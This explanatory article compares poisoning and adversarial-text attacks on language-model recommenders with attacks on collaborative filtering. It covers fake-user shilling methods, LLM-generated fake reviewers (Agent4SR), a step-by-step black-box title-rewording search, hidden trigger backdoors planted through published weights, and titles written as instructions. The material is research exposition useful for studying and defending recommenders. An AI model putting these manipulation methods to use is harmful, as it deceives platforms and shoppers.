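# Poisoning and adversarial text attacks on language-model recommenders, compared with collaborative filtering

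## How do the two kinds of recommender work, and what can an attacker change?

A recommender system picks a short list of items for each user from a catalogue too large to browse. Online shops, video services and news sites use them. A place on the list brings sales or readers, so a seller or publisher has a motive to move an item up the list by means other than improving it. The item they want recommended more often is called the target item.

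For over a decade, the leading recommender systems represented users and items only by ID numbers, according to *Where to Go Next for Recommender Systems?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2023). Those systems use collaborative filtering, which bases recommendations on patterns in who interacted with which items, without using the items' content. More recently, researchers have built language-model recommenders, in which a pretrained language model encodes the items or makes the recommendation itself. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 200 studies, lists industrial deployments at ByteDance, Kuaishou and Amazon. The two kinds of recommender take in different data, and an attacker can only tamper with data that the system takes in.

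### Scoring from interactions

The textbook form of collaborative filtering is matrix factorization, which Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, set out after the Netflix Prize competition. Each user *u* gets a vector $p_u$ and each item *i* a vector $q_i$, typically of 20 to 100 numbers. The predicted liking is their dot product:

$$s(u,i) = p_u \cdot q_i$$

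The numbers in both vectors come from past ratings. The training program goes through the known ratings $r_{ui}$ one at a time, takes the error $e_{ui} = r_{ui} - p_u \cdot q_i$, and shifts both vectors a little to shrink it. For the item, the step is

$$q_i \leftarrow q_i + \gamma\,(e_{ui}\,p_u - \lambda q_i)$$

where γ sets the size of the step and λ keeps the numbers from growing too large. The user's vector moves by the mirror image of the same rule. Once training ends, the system scores the candidate items for a user and shows the K highest, the user's top-K list.

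This calculation doesn't use the item's title, so it would be the same whether item 7391 were a kettle or a film. A vector like this, learned for a single user or item number and not linked to any text, is called an ID embedding. A recommender that represents users and items only by ID embeddings or interaction records is called an ID-based recommender. Later ID-based recommenders replace the dot product with neural networks, but they still learn only from interaction records.

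Koren and colleagues also add a term for each item's general popularity. If the average film rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 above average and a user called Joe rates films 0.3 below average, the first estimate of Joe's rating for *Titanic* is 3.9. The popularity term also comes from ratings and is part of every user's predicted score, so enough fake five-star ratings would raise an item's score for everyone.

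The program handles new items poorly because they have no ratings from which it can learn $q_i$. This is called the cold start problem, and it is a large part of why researchers turned to text.

### Scoring from words

Yuan and colleagues describe the text-based alternative as a replacement: take out the item's ID embedding and put a pretrained encoder in its place. Write $t_i$ for the item's text, $E$ for the language model that turns text into a vector, and $h_u$ for the user's vector, with vectors scaled to length one. The score becomes

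$$s(u,i) = h_u \cdot E(t_i)$$

Now suppose a seller changes the title from $t$ to $t'$ after training, and nothing else changes. In the ID-based system the score moves by $p_u \cdot q_i - p_u \cdot q_i$, which is zero for every user and every possible wording. In the text-based system it moves by

$$h_u \cdot \big(E(t') - E(t)\big)$$

which is zero only if the new wording leaves the encoding where it was, or shifts it in a direction that makes no difference to that user. Averaged over all users, the change equals the mean user vector multiplied by the same shift. A seller who wants a higher average score therefore needs words that carry the item's encoding towards the average user. The words need not appeal to a human reader. Changing an item's text after training, with the model left as it is, is a test-time text attack.

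The zero in the first case applies only to the model's immediate score. A catchier title may still win more clicks from people, and those clicks enter the next training run and raise $q_i$. The zero also holds only for a purely ID-based system. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* that conventional recommenders commonly add descriptions, images and other content to the identity numbers. An attacker can also use text to influence a system that does this.

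The second formula does not show how large the shift is, since an encoder could in principle map two similar titles to almost the same point. Experiments have to measure how far edits move real systems, and most of them use four systems that differ in how much of the score depends on text.

### RecFormer, P5, TALLRec and CoLLM

RecFormer, described in *Text Is All You Need* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2023), is the purest case of the text-based formula because it keeps no table of item embeddings. It is a text-only recommender, meaning one that represents items by their text and uses no item IDs. RecFormer turns each item into a "sentence" by joining its attributes, such as title, brand and category. A user becomes a sequence of these sentences, most recent purchase first. Longformer, a language model designed for long inputs, encodes the user's sequence into one vector and each candidate item,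 alone, into another. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

Li and colleagues encode all items in advance to save computation, so an edited title would take effect without retraining when the platform next re-encodes the item. They also cut each attribute off at 32 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), which limits how much of a seller's text reaches the model.

Recommenders that read item text have a strong advantage on new items. Li and colleagues tested on items that never appeared in training and measured ranking accuracy with NDCG@10, which gives more credit the nearer the right item is to the top of the list. On Amazon pet supplies, the ID-based system SASRec fell from 0.0597 on familiar items to 0.0013 on new ones. RecFormer, which reads item text, fell from 0.0994 to 0.0225, keeping far more of its accuracy. It can rank an item that nobody has bought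 because it uses the item's description, which the seller usually writes.

P5 is harder to classify because it is a language model whose prompts can refer to users and items by number. *Recommendation as Language Processing (RLP)* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) adapts T5, a language model that maps one string of text to another, by rewriting five families of recommendation task as text inputs and outputs: predicting ratings, predicting the next purchase, explaining a choice, summarizing reviews, and recommending directly. The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, splits "item_7391" into "item", "_", "73" and "91", and an extra embedding marks the four pieces as one name. With random numbering, the later platform *OpenP5* (2023) likewise splits item 2048 into "20" and "48". None of these tokens contains any part of the product's title.

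Other P5 prompts name the item by its title. Two of the yes-or-no prompts that Geng and colleagues tested are for nearly the same question, whether an item suits a given user, but one identifies the item by number and the other by title. Rewording the title changes the model's input only in the second prompt. The same trained P5 can therefore be immune or vulnerable to test-time title edits, depending on which template the operator uses.

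Neither template was more accurate in every test. Geng and colleagues had P5 rank 100 candidates, only one of which was right. With the smaller of their two models, the right item reached the top ten for Amazon beauty products 31.2% of the time when items were identified by number and 34.4% when they were identified by title. For toys, the figures were 24.1% by number and 22.3% by title. The larger model did better with titles on all three Amazon datasets.

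The attacker's options can change when P5 has to write out the name of the next item itself. *How to Index Item IDs for Recommendation Foundation Models* (Hua, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compared ways of naming items. With titles as names, the right item reached the top ten for none of the users on Amazon sports goods and for 4.3% on beauty products. When every item had its own new token, the figures were 3.9% and 6.2%. Long titles are hard to reproduce exactly, and unrelated items share words in their titles. An operator who wants P5 to generate items therefore has a reason to use identifiers, which would also prevent attacks through titles. However, one of the paper's proposed schemes builds the identifier from the item's metadata, so a seller who misstated the product's category before the platform assigned identifiers could still influence the identifier.

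TALLRec puts a plain question to a much larger model. Bao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *TALLRec*, tuned LLaMA-7B, an open language model from Meta with seven billion parameters, first on general instructions and then on recommendation examples. They used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Each example opens with an instruction to judge from the user's history whether the user will enjoy the new item, and to answer "Yes" or "No". The data follow:

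> User's liked items: GodFather. User's disliked items: Star Wars. Target new movie: Iron Man

The correct answer for this user is "No". When researchers need a numeric score instead of a word, they use the probability that the model assigns to "Yes". Like RecFormer, TALLRec uses only text, but it takes the history and the candidate in one prompt instead of encoding them separately. The only information it receives about the candidate is the words "Iron Man".

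The tuned LLaMA model learns from very little data. Bao and colleagues trained it on 64 film examples and measured an AUC of 67.5%. AUC is the probability that a model scores a liked item above a disliked one, so random guessing gives 50%. Four ID-based models trained on the same 64 examples scored between 49.9% and 51.5%. The tuned model must be relying mostly on what LLaMA had already learned about film titles, since 64 examples could hardly teach it a catalogue.

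CoLLM joins the two formulas. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *CoLLM*, keep a prompt much like TALLRec's and add two slots, one for the user and one for the target item. A separately trained collaborative filter supplies $p_u$ and $q_i$, and a small neural network $g$ converts them into vectors of the kind the language model uses for words. The score is then

$$s(u,i) = P(\text{Yes} \mid T_u,\ t_i,\ g(p_u),\ g(q_i))$$

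where $T_u$ stands for the titles in the user's history. This is a hybrid recommender, one that uses both item text and ID embeddings. A title edit changes $t_i$ and leaves $g(q_i)$ alone, so its effect depends on how much weight the tuned model puts on each.

Zhang and colleagues first tune the language model on the text-only part of the prompt, then freeze it and train only the part that brings in the ID embeddings. The model therefore learns to recommend from titles before the prompt includes any ID embeddings, and removing the two embedding slots leaves TALLRec. Adding the embeddings raised AUC from 0.7375 to 0.8109 on Amazon books and from 0.7097 to 0.7295 on films.

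### Four points of entry

An attacker can change the interactions, the item text, the training process, or the prompt and user history used when the system makes a recommendation. Different people have access to each of these.

Anyone who can register accounts can add **interactions**. In a fake-user attack, also called shilling or injection, the attacker invents accounts and has them rate or buy things. This is a form of data poisoning, which means changing a model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. It takes effect only when the platform retrains the model. All ID-based recommenders learn from interactions, as do language-model recommenders tuned on purchase records, including all four systems above. The cruder attacks require knowing at most which items are popular, while more refined ones require more. *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based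 Recommendation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested two methods that generate realistic fake profiles and gave each method 20% of the training data. An outsider would have to collect that data from public reviews, if the site publishes them.

**Item text** comes from whoever lists the item, such as a marketplace seller or an article's publisher. It is the only entry point that an attacker can hold legitimately, since rewording one's own listing is normal business. To find wording that works, a program in the *Stealthy Attack* experiments tries out many versions of a title. Character-level methods insert typos or punctuation, and word-level methods swap words for similar ones. After each trial, the program obtains the target item's average result over a random 10% of users, and it keeps the changes that help. This is a black-box attack because the program sees the model's outputs but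 not its parameters.

A real seller can make the edits but would rarely see those outputs. Zhang and colleagues concede in the same study that querying a large commercial recommender this way is difficult. The usual workaround is to train a surrogate model, a copy that imitates the system under attack. The attacker searches for good wordings on the copy and hopes they also work on the real system.

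**The training process** is mostly inaccessible to sellers. An employee could alter it, as could a contractor who supplies training examples or anyone who publishes model weights that others download. Published weights are a plausible route because reusing them is normal practice in the field. Zhang and colleagues, for example, took RecFormer's pretrained weights and P5's tuned weights from public repositories for their attack study. An attacker who can alter training typically tries to plant a hidden trigger, a word or phrase that makes the trained model recommend any item whose text contains it. Sellers get limited access to training whenever a platform trains on listings they wrote.

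The platform's software builds **the prompt** by adding **the user's history** to a template when the user opens the page. The platform's staff control the prompt's wording, as does any outside service that passes requests to the model. An attacker can alter the history by taking over the user's account or through a browser extension that can click on the user's behalf. ID-based systems such as SASRec also compute recommendations from a recent history, so false clicks are a problem for both kinds of recommender.

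Unlike collaborative filtering, language-model recommenders take instructions and data in one string of text. In TALLRec and CoLLM, the target item's title appears a few words away from the question the model has to answer, and a seller could write a title that reads as an instruction. The prompt also includes the titles of past purchases, so a seller's wording can appear when the system scores a different item for a past customer.

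### Measures of success

The most direct measure is the exposure rate, the share of users whose top-K list contains the target item:

$$\text{exposure}_i = \frac{\text{users with item } i \text{ in their top-K list}}{\text{all users}}$$

Suppose a shop shows each of its 1,000 users a list of 50 items. A kettle appears in 4 of the lists, so its exposure rate is 4/1,000, or 0.004. After the seller rewords its title, the kettle appears in 15 lists, and the rate rises to 0.015. The relative improvement is (15 − 4)/4, or 275%, but 985 users still do not have the kettle on their list. Large percentage improvements in this literature often start from a base this small.

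Recommendation lists have a fixed length, so if every user sees K items out of a catalogue of N, the average exposure rate over all items is exactly K/N. The Amazon toys dataset in the *Stealthy Attack* study has 11,924 items, which gives an average of 0.0042 with lists of 50. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.0044 for their randomly chosen target items before any attack. An attack that raised an item's exposure rate to 0.015 on that dataset would take it from about average to between three and four times the average.

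Calculating exposure rates requires ranking the full catalogue for each user. RecFormer can do this with little computation because it stores its encodings. A model that answers yes or no about one item at a time would need a separate run for every pair of user and item, or about 231 million runs on the toys dataset. For P5, TALLRec and CoLLM, Zhang and colleagues therefore report propensity, the model's average predicted probability that users will interact with the target item.

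Propensity is a less precise guide, because an item's probability can rise without the item overtaking any of its rivals. Percentage improvements in propensity also depend heavily on the starting level. Before any attack, TALLRec's average propensity for target items was 0.04 on sports goods and 0.55 on toys, so an increase of 0.05 would be a 125% improvement on sports goods and a 9% improvement on toys.

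Many studies report the hit ratio at K (HR@K), but they define it in two ways. In accuracy studies, such as P5, it is the share of test cases in which the item the user chose appears in the top K. In promotion studies, it is how often the *target* item appears there, which equals the exposure rate if the study counts every user once. The number of candidates matters as much as K. A random ranking puts a given item in the top ten 10% of the time with 100 candidates, but only 0.08% of the time with the 12,101 items in the Amazon beauty dataset, so hit ratios from the two set-ups are not comparable.

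Studies of hidden triggers count the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the item carrying the trigger is recommended.

Attackers also want to go unnoticed. A fall in the system's overall accuracy could expose them, so researchers compare NDCG@10 or AUC before and after the attack. For edited titles, Zhang and colleagues also count the words changed, measure how close the new title stays to the old one in meaning and wording, and compute its perplexity, which is how improbable the title is under a separate language model. They count the queries the attack needs per item too, but as a measure of effectiveness, with fewer queries meaning a more effective attack.

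## How is a collaborative filter poisoned, and how well does it work?

Fake-user attacks work because collaborative filtering treats two items as related when the same people choose both, and two people as similar when they choose the same items. One of the oldest kinds of collaborative filter compares items directly, without learning vectors, so the effect of an attack is easy to calculate.

### A worked example

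Suppose a shop records only whether each customer bought each item. It measures the link between two items by cosine similarity, which on yes/no data is the number of shared buyers divided by the square root of the product of the two buyer counts:

$$\text{sim}(i,j) = \frac{n_{ij}}{\sqrt{n_i\,n_j}}$$

To score an item for a customer, the shop adds up the item's similarities to everything the customer has bought.

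A popular coffee grinder has 100 buyers. The target item, an obscure brand of filter paper, has one buyer, who doesn't own the grinder, so the similarity is 0. The seller registers 20 accounts and buys both items with each. The grinder now has 120 buyers and the filter paper 21, and they share 20:

$$\frac{20}{\sqrt{120 \times 21}} \approx 0.40$$

Whether 0.40 is enough depends on how competing products score. Suppose a rival brand has 50 real buyers, 25 of whom also bought the grinder. Its similarity to the grinder was 0.35 before the attack and is 0.32 afterwards, because the fake purchases inflated the grinder's buyer count. For a customer who has bought only the grinder, the target now ranks above the rival.

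If the grinder has 1,000 genuine buyers, twenty accounts raise the similarity only to 20/√(1,020 × 21), or about 0.14, and the seller would need about 192 accounts to reach 0.40. When the target has almost no genuine buyers, the similarity is close to √(f/(p + f)), where f is the number of fake users and p is the number of genuine buyers of the popular item. The ratio of fake to genuine buyers therefore matters more than the number of accounts, which is one reason to state an attack's budget as a share of real users. The more popular item may still be the better choice, since a weak link to 1,000 customers can put the target on more lists than a strong link to 100.

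Genuine buyers of the target also weaken the attack. If the filter paper already had 100 buyers, none of whom owned the grinder with 100 buyers, the same 20 accounts would raise the similarity between the two products to only 0.17.

### Choosing the fake data by optimization

The seller in the example picked the grinder by hand. More advanced attacks search for the best fake data, and the search has two levels because the system trains on whatever the attacker supplies:

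$$\max_{F}\; A\big(\theta^*(F)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(F) = \arg\min_{\theta} L(\theta;\, D \cup F)$$

Here D is the real data and F is the fake data. The inner problem is ordinary training, in which the system finds the parameters θ* that minimize its loss L on D and F together. In the outer problem, the attacker uses A to measure how much the trained system helps the target among real users, and picks the F that helps it most. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses this form for poisoning attacks on recommenders in general.

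The attacker also has a budget. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as two limits: the ratio of fake to real users, and the number of items in each fake profile. Trying every combination within the budget is infeasible. For 50 profiles of 90 items each from a catalogue of 1,682 films, the number of combinations has over 14,000 digits by the paper's formula, and testing each one requires retraining the model.

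Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, found a shortcut for matrix factorization. At the end of training, an item's vector $q_i$ balances the errors of everyone who rated the item. If fake user *f* then changes its rating of item *i* slightly, and the user vectors stay where they are, the item's vector moves at the rate

$$\frac{\partial q_i}{\partial r_{fi}} = \Big(\lambda I + \sum_{u \in U_i} p_u p_u^\top\Big)^{-1} p_f$$

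where $U_i$ is everyone who rated the item, real or fake. If every vector were the single number 1, the right-hand side would be 1/(λ + number of raters), so an item with many genuine ratings is hard to shift, as in the shop example. The formula also shows why a fake user's other ratings matter. They determine $p_f$, which sets the direction of the move, and the attacker wants that direction to raise the item's score for real users.

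The attack starts with random fake profiles. It retrains the model, uses this gradient to adjust the fake ratings in the direction that helps the target, brings them back within the permitted range, and repeats. On MovieLens, a public set of film ratings, the optimized profiles raised a chosen film's predicted rating more than random ones did. Li and colleagues did not measure how often the film appeared in users' recommendation lists. They also assumed that the attacker knows the algorithm, its parameters and all the data, which few real sellers would. They defend this assumption as a way to test the worst case.

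Neighbourhood methods need a different approach. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems*, attacked a system that finds the 30 users most similar to each customer and predicts the customer's liking for an item from those neighbours' ratings:

$$\text{score}(u,i) = \sum_{v\,\in\,\text{neighbours of } u \text{ who rated } i} \text{sim}(u,v)\; r_{vi}$$

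A fake user outside a customer's 30 nearest neighbours has no influence on that customer. The attack, UNAttack, therefore minimizes a loss with two parts. The first falls as the fake user becomes more similar to a customer than the customer's current neighbours are. The second falls as the target item's score overtakes those of items already on the customer's recommendation list. UNAttack builds fake users one at a time, adding each to the data before building the next.

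### Random, Bandwagon, AUSH and Leg-UP

Later studies, including studies of language-model recommenders, use four ready-made methods as baselines. Each normally gives the target the highest rating and pads the profile with other items, called fillers. The methods differ mainly in how they choose and rate the fillers.

The Random attack picks filler items at random and draws their ratings from a bell curve with the same mean and spread as all ratings on the site. The attacker needs only those two numbers, which are easy to guess. The method is weak because it scatters the fake users' choices. If 20 accounts each bought ten random items from a catalogue of 2,000, the chance that any of them bought a particular popular item along with the target would be about one in ten.

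Bandwagon adds a few of the site's most popular items to every profile and rates them as highly as possible, so the attacker also needs to know what is popular. This is close to what the seller did with the coffee grinder, but that example makes the method look more effective than it is. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles*, note that Random and Bandwagon work less well on systems that compare items than on systems that compare users.

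Lin and colleagues' method, AUSH, copies part of a real user's rating history as a template. A neural network called the generator then fills in ratings for a few items that the attacker has selected. The generator learns to predict how the real user would have rated those items, and to fool a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell real profiles from fake ones. This basic training doesn't measure whether the target item rises.

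Leg-UP adds that measurement. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles*, train a surrogate model on the real and fake data together and tune the generator to minimize

$$-\sum_{u} \log \frac{\exp s(u,t)}{\sum_{j} \exp s(u,j)}$$

where *t* is the target, *j* runs over all items, and the scores come from the surrogate. The loss falls when the target's score rises relative to other items' scores for real users. Leg-UP also learns separate rating habits for each fake user, so that the same level of liking might become five stars from one and four from a pickier one.

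Neither AUSH nor Leg-UP requires knowledge of the model under attack, but both need individual users' ratings. Lin and colleagues argue in the 2020 paper that AUSH needs no more prior knowledge than the simpler attacks, because users can generally see one another's ratings. The 2022 paper cites Yelp and Dianping, two review sites for local businesses, as examples of sites where users' histories are public. Gu, Liu and colleagues argue in *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2025) that attackers usually cannot get this data.

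### IndirectAD: a few accounts and a second item

In *IndirectAD*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the smallest attacks, with fake users equal to 0.1% and 0.05% of the user base. On their four datasets, that meant between 1 and 15 accounts. They write that earlier attacks typically needed at least 1%, or 10,000 accounts on a site with a million users.

IndirectAD promotes a second item, which Mao and colleagues call the trigger item, and ties the target to it. The trigger item is an ordinary catalogue item, unrelated to hidden trigger words in text. The attacker trains a surrogate on part of the site's data, tries one round of poisoning for each candidate item, and picks the candidate that responds best. Every fake user then interacts with both the trigger item and the target, and further optimization adjusts the rest of the profile. The trigger item plays the same role as the coffee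 grinder in the earlier example, except that the attacker chooses it for how easily its ranking moves. When Mao and colleagues instead chose an item that already ranked unusually high among the targeted users, the attack was about half as effective on matrix factorization with a budget of 0.1%.

They tested three systems that learn only from interactions: WRMF, a form of matrix factorization for yes/no data, and two neural networks, ItemAE and Mult-VAE. On Amazon books, ten fake accounts raised the target's hit ratio in the top 20 from zero to 1.14% on WRMF and 0.76% on both neural networks. The average item in that catalogue of 20,679 would score about 0.10%. Five accounts raised the target's ratio to 0.38% on WRMF, 0.10% on ItemAE and 0.48% on Mult-VAE.

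Those figures are for a cluster of users with similar tastes. For randomly chosen users, the figure with ten accounts on WRMF was 0.40%. The target also remained near the bottom of most users' rankings. In one set of runs, its average position after the attack was around 20,340th of 20,679.

The paper's evidence that IndirectAD outperforms an earlier optimized attack is weaker than its main results suggest. In those results, the earlier attack scored zero on Amazon books against WRMF with the same ten accounts. In a later experiment with the same dataset and recommender and randomly chosen users, it scored 0.31% and IndirectAD scored 0.74%. On MovieLens, the hit ratio was 5.82% without an attack and 6.20% with a single fake account, a smaller difference than between two measurements without any attack (5.36% and 5.82%). The Amazon results are better evidence that an attack with very few fake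 accounts can work, although it reaches few users.

### Agent4SR: fake users from a language model

Gu and colleagues instead used many accounts and very little data. Their attack, Agent4SR, uses GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to invent the fake users. From the target's title and category, the model describes a person who would like the item, including their age, occupation, interests and reviewing habits. In response to a second prompt, it checks whether this person would really prefer the target, and starts again if not. Each invented user then looks through batches of items that the site displays, and rates and reviews some of them. Reviews of items other than the target mention features that those items share with it. If the target is a computer screen, a review of a game controller might praise it as an immersive "peripheral device".

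Agent4SR needs no ratings from real users and no copy of the recommender. By default, it added fake accounts equal to 5% of the number of real users, or about 172 on the Amazon books data, 135 on car products and 44 on pet supplies.

Two of the four attacked systems used only ratings. These were NMF, a matrix factorization that allows no negative numbers, and a neural version called NeuNMF. After an attack by Agent4SR, which uses a language model, the target's top-ten hit ratio on NMF was 18.9% for books, 6.2% for car products and 9.3% for pet supplies. On NeuNMF it was 5.5%, 2.3% and 18.9%. Agent4SR beat every simpler attack in five of these six tests, but on books with NMF the margin was tiny. It scored 18.91%, against 18.86% for a rule that gives popular items the highest rating and random fillers the lowest.

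The other two systems, both called Dual-Tower, read reviews as well as learning ID embeddings, so they are not purely ID-based. One combines the two kinds of information early in the calculation and the other late. Their hit ratios after the attack were far lower, at 1.1% and 0.6% for books. These results do not show that reading text protects a recommender, because the Dual-Tower systems also differ from NMF in design, and the main results do not include hit ratios from before the attack. In the early-combining system, the fake text helped the attacker, since the hit ratio on books fell from 1.12% to 0.72% without the written reviews.

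### Budgets and hit ratios compared

The table sets these results beside the older attacks, on systems that use only interactions or ratings.

| Attack | Source | System and data | Fake users, as share of real users | Target's hit ratio after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndirectAD | Mao and colleagues | WRMF, Amazon books | 0.1% (10 accounts) | 1.1% (top 20) |
| Agent4SR | Gu and colleagues | NMF, Amazon books | 5% (about 172) | 18.9% (top 10) |
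| Random | Gu and colleagues | NMF, Amazon books | 5% (about 172) | 10.0% (top 10) |
| Leg-UP | Lin and colleagues | NMF, MovieLens 100K | 5.3% (50) | 24.6% (top 10) |
| AUSH | Lin and colleagues | NMF, MovieLens 100K | 5.3% (50) | 18.5% (top 10) |
| Bandwagon | Lin and colleagues | NMF, MovieLens 100K | 5.3% (50) | 12.6% (top 10) |
| Random | Lin and colleagues | NMF, MovieLens 100K | 5.3% (50) | 10.0% (top 10) |
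| UNAttack | Chen and colleagues | 30 nearest users, Amazon video | 2% (about 48) | 17.9% (top 20) |

The rows for MovieLens 100K are comparable with one another. The others differ in list length, catalogue and users. For example, the two Amazon books datasets have 20,679 and 3,569 items. With 0.5% of users, or about 12 accounts, UNAttack raised the target's hit ratio on the Amazon video data from 0.4% to 9.1%, which casts doubt on the idea that earlier attacks needed 1%.

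The ranking of the four standard attacks depends on the system. Leg-UP had the best result in 30 of 42 combinations of dataset and model, but that comparison did not include AUSH. In a separate comparison, AUSH beat Leg-UP on all three datasets when attacking NeuMF, a neural recommender, by 31% to 18% on MovieLens. On FilmTrust, a smaller film dataset, Random beat AUSH on NMF by 31% to 28%. The choice of target items or settings may matter as much as the method. AUSH's hit ratio on NMF with Amazon car products was 5.4% in the 2020 paper and 14.7% in the 2022 paper, although both used the same number of fake accounts.

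Adding accounts helped Leg-UP on only some datasets. Against NeuMF on FilmTrust, going from 25 to 75 accounts raised the hit ratio from 10% to 62%. On Amazon car products, going from 38 to 64 accounts lowered it from 38% to 32%.

Avoiding detection also makes an attack less effective. Removing the discriminator that keeps Leg-UP's profiles realistic raised the attack's hit ratio against NeuMF on MovieLens from 18% to 56%.

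An attack may also be weaker on the real system than on the surrogate used to tune its fake users. Xie and colleagues tuned an attack on WRMF, using a larger MovieLens dataset. It increased the targets' hit ratio by 32% on WRMF, but by only 16% to 22% on three other ID-based models (BPR, LightGCN and SGL). To reduce this loss, their method, SharpAP, shifts the surrogate's parameters slightly in the direction that weakens the attack most, then tunes the fake users against the shifted model.

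This loss does not always occur. Chen and colleagues tried fake users designed for the neighbourhood system on BPRMF, a matrix factorization, and NCF, a neural recommender. On Amazon video, with 2% fake users, the hit ratios were 41% on BPRMF and 33% on NCF, both higher than on the neighbourhood system. These transfer results need some caution, because the Random attack on BPRMF scored 8.7% with 1% fake users but only 1.3% with 2%.

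In the same study, the attacks were much less effective when the system had more genuine data. On MovieLens, where the average user had rated 106 films, neither Random nor Bandwagon moved randomly chosen targets on the neighbourhood system, even with 2% fake users. UNAttack reached 9.1%, about half its result on Amazon video, where the average user had rated ten items.

Chen and colleagues also report the largest relative gains for obscure items, whose hit ratio rose 827-fold on FilmTrust, compared with 15-fold for randomly chosen items. The multiples differ because obscure items start with a much lower hit ratio. With 1% fake users, the hit ratio rose by about eight percentage points for obscure items, random items and items that the system was already recommending to 40% of users.

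## How far can a reworded title move an item in RecFormer, P5, TALLRec and CoLLM?

Unlike a fake-user attack, rewording a title requires no extra accounts or retraining, as long as the recommender takes titles as input. Zhang and colleagues studied such edits in *Stealthy Attack*, which they presented in August 2024 at ACL, a conference on language processing. To their knowledge, they were the first to attack a language-model recommender. They attacked RecFormer, P5, TALLRec and CoLLM, which date from 2022 and 2023.

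The data are Amazon reviews in three categories: beauty, toys and games, and sports and outdoors. Zhang and colleagues kept only users and items with at least five interactions, then randomly picked 10% of the items in each category as targets. This gave about 1,190 target items for toys, so the averages don't depend on a few hand-picked products. They edited only the titles.

Zhang and colleagues made some of the edits without consulting the recommender. The simplest was to add a few words of praise to the end of the title, drawn at random from a list that includes "great", "fantastic" and "!!!". For another, they asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, to rewrite the title attractively, and one of their prompts told it that it was a marketing expert. The remaining edits came from a program that tested many versions of each title on the recommender.

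### The search loop

The program needs a number to push up, which is the target's exposure rate for RecFormer and its propensity for the other three models. Let U′ be a random 10% of users, and let f(u, t′) be the result for user *u* when the item has the title t′: a 1 or 0 for RecFormer, depending on whether the item is in the user's top 50, and a predicted probability for the others. The program looks for

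$$\max_{t'}\; \frac{1}{|U'|}\sum_{u \in U'} f(u, t')$$

among titles that stay close to the original. There are far too many possible titles to try them all, so the word-level attacks proceed one word at a time:

1. Remove or mask each word of the title in turn and query the model, to find out which words affect the result most.
2. Take the most influential word and generate replacements for it.
3. Throw out any replacement that breaks the rules on similarity to the original.
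4. Query the model with each remaining version and keep the best one if it beats the current title.
5. Stop if the gain has passed a set threshold. Otherwise go on to the next word.

The character-level attacks follow the same pattern but alter spelling or punctuation instead of using new words. The threshold for success was a rise of 0.05 in exposure rate for RecFormer, 0.3 in propensity for P5, and 0.15 for TALLRec and CoLLM.

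One toy in the study, titled "Little People Surprise Sounds Fun Park", has an exposure rate of 0.0111 in RecFormer, or about 215 of some 19,400 users. All four search attacks changed the word "People".

DeepWordBug introduces typos. Its version, "Little ePople", raised the exposure rate to 0.0701. PuncAttack inserts punctuation, and "Little P-eople" reached 0.0496.

TextFooler swaps words for near-synonyms. Each replacement's word vector must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 to the original word's, and its part of speech must match, although nouns and verbs may replace each other. The new title must also score at least 0.8 on a separate measure of sentence similarity. "Little Inhabitants" passed these checks and reached 0.0702, or about 1,360 users.

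BertAttack hides a word and has BERT, an older language model, propose up to 48 words that would fit the gap. The attack applies the same sentence-level rule but doesn't require the new word to resemble the old one. This produced the title "Little joe Surprise Sounds Fun Park", which had an exposure rate of 0.0326.

A typo such as "ePople" can help a product even though no shopper prefers it. A misspelled word usually splits into different tokens from the correct one, which shifts the title's encoding. Many such shifts would presumably hurt the item or do nothing, but the program tries several and keeps one that happens to move the item closer to more users.

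### RecFormer before and after fine-tuning

Zhang and colleagues first attacked the zero-shot version of RecFormer, which uses the published pretrained weights without further training on any category. They then fine-tuned the model on each category's purchase data and attacked it again. The table gives the targets' average exposure rate.

| Edit | Sports, zero-shot | Beauty, zero-shot | Toys, zero-shot | Sports, fine-tuned | Beauty, fine-tuned | Toys, fine-tuned |
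|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00282 | 0.00458 | 0.00439 | 0.00261 | 0.00432 | 0.00429 |
| Praise words | 0.00242 | 0.00389 | 0.00439 | 0.00219 | 0.00390 | 0.00407 |
| GPT rewrite | 0.00293 | 0.00583 | 0.00547 | 0.00263 | 0.00356 | 0.00392 |
| PuncAttack | 0.01138 | 0.01654 | 0.01241 | 0.00932 | 0.01270 | 0.01214 |
| DeepWordBug | 0.01488 | 0.02134 | 0.01595 | 0.00835 | 0.01348 | 0.01268 |
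| BertAttack | 0.01371 | 0.02705 | 0.01384 | 0.01111 | 0.01949 | 0.01381 |
| TextFooler | 0.01547 | 0.02844 | 0.02232 | 0.01074 | 0.01886 | 0.01725 |

On sports goods, rewording titles with TextFooler raised the share of users to whom zero-shot RecFormer showed the average target item from 0.282% to 1.547%. The category has 35,598 users, so the item went from about 100 recommendation lists to about 550. That is a 448% increase, but more than 98% of users still don't see the item.

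The blind edits did very little by comparison. On average, inserting praise words lowered the target's exposure in five of the six RecFormer columns and left it unchanged in the sixth, although Zhang and colleagues write that even inserting words can raise exposure to some extent. GPT's rewrites raised exposure by 4% to 27% in zero-shot RecFormer. Once the model was fine-tuned, they made almost no difference on sports goods and lowered exposure by 18% on beauty products and 9% on toys. The large gains therefore came from querying the model, and a seller who only writes a catchier title shouldn't expect them.

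GPT rewrote the titles here from a single instruction, without feedback on how they performed. The 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues describes some later methods that optimize the prompt or imitate the platform's style to make such rewrites more effective.

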